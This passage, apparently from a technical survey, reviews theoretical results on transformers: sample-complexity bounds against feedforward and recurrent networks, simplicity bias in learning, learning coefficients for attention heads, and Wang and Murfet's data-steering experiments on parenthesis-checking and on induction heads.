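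Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, answered that question for a similar task. Their lower bound for feedforward networks holds under these conditions:

- The input has N tokens, each a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers, and one random pointer t that all positions share.
- The answer is u · x_t, where u is an unknown vector of length 1.
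- The first layer is fully connected across all the tokens. The later layers can have any form and width.
- Training either ends where the gradient of the loss plus a penalty on squared first-layer weights is zero, or finds the smallest first-layer weights that fit the data.

For some u, the expected squared error with n examples is then at least 1 − n/(Nd), where always answering zero gives an error of 1. With 1,000 tokens of 10 numbers each, 5,000 examples leave an error of at least 0.5. This is because such training turns the first-layer weights into combinations of the training inputs, so the network responds to only n of the Nd directions in which a new input can vary.

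For a transformer with q heads, where q is the number of tokens each answer depends on, they proved an upper bound that depends on N only logarithmically. If we ignore constants and logarithms and limit the output size, the bound guarantees an error of 0.1 on the task above after about 12,300 examples. The feedforward network needs at least 9,000 examples when N = 1,000 and at least 900,000 when N = 100,000, so the proved gap appears only for long sequences. The upper bound also assumes that training finds the best weights within a size limit and that the transformer receives the pointers in a convenient form.

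Attention has no such advantage over recurrent networks on this task. A recurrent network reads the tokens in order, updates an internal state with the same weights at each step, and can also learn the rule from a number of examples that hardly depends on N. The feedforward network needs more examples because it has to learn u separately at every position. Weight sharing removes that need with or without attention, as it does for images.

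Attention matters when every position has its own pointer. The recurrent network must then carry information about nearly all the tokens in its state.

| Task | Feedforward | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pointer for all positions | at least Nd | almost independent of N | almost independent of N |
| A separate pointer at each position | at least Nd | at least N^c, for some c > 0 | almost independent of N |

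The lower bound for recurrent networks is weak because the theorem does not give c. If c were 0.1, lengthening the sequence from 100 to 10,000 tokens would raise the bound by a factor of only 1.6. The bound also applies only to a learner that picks the smallest weights that fit. Such a learner memorizes a small training set because doing so takes smaller weights than solving the task.

A transformer with too few heads can fail however much data it is trained on. For one target that depends on the lengths of the q chosen tokens, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer with H heads has an approximation error of at least 1 − (q + d)H/(qd). With q = 4 and d = 100, that is 0.74 for one head and 0.48 for two.

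### Simple functions and simple statistics first

One measure of a function's simplicity is its sensitivity, the number of inputs that would each change the output if changed alone. The parity of 20 bits has a sensitivity of 20. The AND of three bits has an average sensitivity of 0.75, because flipping a bit changes the output only if the other two are both 1. A function that depends on only three inputs has a sensitivity of at most 3, however long the sequence, so a preference for low sensitivity fits well with learning sparse functions.

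*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Vasudeva and colleagues on this preference in transformers, and work by Bhattamishra and colleagues that found a simplicity bias in how transformers learn sparse Boolean functions. Transformers can still learn sensitive functions. In experiments by Edelman and colleagues, they learned the parity of three hidden bits among as many as 20, and their accuracy jumped abruptly from chance to perfect.

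Transformers also learn simple statistics of text before complex ones. Belrose and colleagues found that the Pythia language models first learn how common each token is and then how common each pair of neighbouring tokens is. To study longer-range structure, Rende and colleagues made artificial copies of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each copy kept only interactions involving up to a fixed number of tokens. They trained a four-block transformer on the real text and tested it on the copies. For about 20 passes through the data, its loss fell almost equally on all the copies. The loss levelled off after about 60 passes on the copies with only low-order interactions, but kept falling on those with high-order interactions.

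*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains the start of this sequence in a one-layer transformer with small starting weights. While the token vectors are near zero, the query and key weights have no first-order effect on the loss. The token vectors and output weights therefore learn overall token frequencies first. Attention develops only after that, and initially favours the most common token. Training passes near saddle points on the way, as in the saddle-to-saddle account of heads that form one after another. The simplified Muon optimizer removes that ordering of the heads.

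These findings concern the order of learning within one type of network. Rende and colleagues note that convolutional networks also learn simple functions before complex ones, so this order alone does not explain why a transformer would generalize better than a convolutional network.

### The learning coefficient of attention

Many weight changes leave an attention layer's function unchanged. The scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices, so a matching change to one matrix can cancel an invertible linear change to the other, as in a two-layer linear network. The same is true of the value and output matrices, and swapping whole heads also leaves the function unchanged, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) sets out.

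We can work out λ exactly for a single softmax head, assuming varied inputs and Gaussian noise in the answers. Suppose each token is a vector of 8 numbers, each query and key is a vector of 2 numbers, and the value matrix is 8 × 8, with no separate output matrix. The head then has 16 weights for queries, 16 for keys and 64 for values, or 96 in total.

The query–key freedom makes 4 of the 96 parameter directions flat, and for a typical target no others are flat. If all tokens in a sequence are equal, the output is the value matrix applied to that token, so the function determines the value matrix. Sequences with two different tokens then determine the scores. The remaining 92 directions all change the function to first order, so λ = 92/2 = 46.

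Simpler targets have lower learning coefficients. If the true head weights all positions equally, the query–key product must be zero. Aoyagi and Watanabe's 2005 formula gives a coefficient of 7.5 for that product, and the value weights add 32, for a total of 39.5. If the true output is zero, only the value weights have to be near zero.

| True function of the head | λ |
|---|---|
| Typical attention pattern | 46 |
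| Equal attention to all positions | 39.5 |
| Zero output | 32 |

These values do not depend on sequence length, because the head applies the same weights at every position. In the shared-pointer task, a linear model with one shared readout u has λ = d/2, while a model with a separate readout for each position has λ = Nd/2. With N = 1,000 and d = 10, these values are 5 and 5,000. The learning coefficient reproduces the main advantage over feedforward networks, but counting weights does too, as in the linear convolutional example.

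Exact learning coefficients do not seem to have been published for softmax attention. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues list the models with known coefficients, and the list includes no attention networks. Aoyagi extends results for linear networks to the softmax function, but this alone does not cover attention, which multiplies the value vectors by the softmax weights.

Finding λ for deeper networks first requires knowing which weight settings give the same function. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) solves this for typical weights at any depth when there is no softmax. For normalized attention, it gives a proof for one layer and checks a conjecture numerically for deeper networks. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) extends the analysis to deep normalized networks but leaves some softmax cases open. Wherever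 the answer is known, λ for a typical target is half the dimension of the set of functions the network can express.

Upper bounds are easier to find. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) recommends calculating the learning coefficient λ where the set of best weights is smooth, which gives an upper bound for any statistical model. For example, an attention layer with 512-dimensional vectors and eight heads of size 64 has 1,048,576 weights. The matrix symmetries make 65,536 directions flat, or 6.25 per cent, so λ is at most half the remaining 983,040, or 491,520.

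If the target needs only four heads, the other four can have zero output matrices, which leaves their query, key and value weights free. Each spare head then adds at most 16,384 to λ instead of 61,440, and the bound falls to 311,296. This is well below the regular value of 524,288, but like the bounds for convolutional networks, it does not rank architectures.

### Measuring single heads

Researchers can estimate a local learning coefficient for a single attention head by sampling that head's weights while keeping all the others fixed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* uses these estimates to track how the heads of a two-layer language model take on different roles during training.

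Estimates of λ for separate heads need not add up to the estimate for the whole network. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that one head can be split into two that have the same query–key product and whose outputs add up to the original output. Only the sum of the two outputs then matters. The simplest analogue is the loss (a + b)², where λ is 1/2 whether a varies alone, b varies alone, or both vary together. Adding the estimates for separate heads can therefore count the same constraint twice.

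### Steering a transformer between two algorithms

In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet used local learning coefficients to choose training data. In their main task, a network decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. They left out of the training data every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, such as "))((". Two rules then fit all the training data, one that checks the nesting and one that only compares the two counts. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, because only the nesting rule rejects them.

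Since both rules fit perfectly, singular learning theory predicts that the posterior favours the one with the lower coefficient. Wang and Murfet tried to change this balance as follows:

1. They took 30 small transformers from an earlier study, some close to each rule.
2. For each of 1,024 training strings, they estimated how giving that string more weight would change the local coefficient of each network. The estimate comes from how the loss on that string varies together with the total loss as the weights wander near the trained solution.
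3. They looked for strings with very different effects on the three networks closest to the nesting rule and the three closest to the counting rule.
4. They generated more strings of the two kinds they found, replaced some of the negative examples with them, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

One kind, "almost nested", was correct apart from two extra closing parentheses. In the other, "almost equal", the numbers of opening and closing parentheses differed by two, and the string tended to have more closing than opening parentheses along the way. Both rules reject all these strings, so neither kind distinguishes the two rules.

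| Training data | Predicted shift | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | towards counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | towards nesting | 0.497 |

Both shifts went in the direction the theory predicted, though it did not predict their size. The prediction required trained networks of both kinds, but it was about new training runs, unlike the studies that only observed λ̂ changing along with generalization.

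The mechanism worked as intended in only one of the two cases. The "almost nested" strings raised λ̂ for networks that used the nesting rule and barely changed it for the others. The "almost equal" strings should have raised λ̂ for networks that used the counting rule, but they lowered it for all the networks, and most for those that used the nesting rule. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes to the data were too large for a calculation that assumes tiny ones.

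Training also did not behave like a draw from the posterior. With 200,000 examples, a difference of 1 between the two learning coefficients would give odds of about 200,000 to 1, apart from bounded terms. Yet of the networks trained on the original data, some learned one rule and some the other. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between SGD and the posterior is a hypothesis. They report no comparison with a simpler way of choosing strings, such as picking those on which one type of network has the higher loss, so it is unclear how much the learning coefficient contributed.

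A second experiment used a language model with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads. Such models develop induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Wang and Murfet used similar measurements to identify the tokens most closely tied to this circuit, then multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 during training, with four models for each setting. A factor of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Factors of 2 and 4 made them form earlier, and the models with a factor of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

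This result is less surprising because the tokens were mostly repetitions of earlier word pairs, which induction heads predict. The measurements took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

All the networks in these experiments were transformers, and no published work appears to compare λ̂ for a transformer with λ̂ for another architecture on the same data. The parentheses task would suit such a comparison because the earlier study found that the share of networks learning each rule depends on the architecture, as well as on the random start and the penalty on large weights. Wang and Murfet did not test whether learning coefficients predict that dependence.
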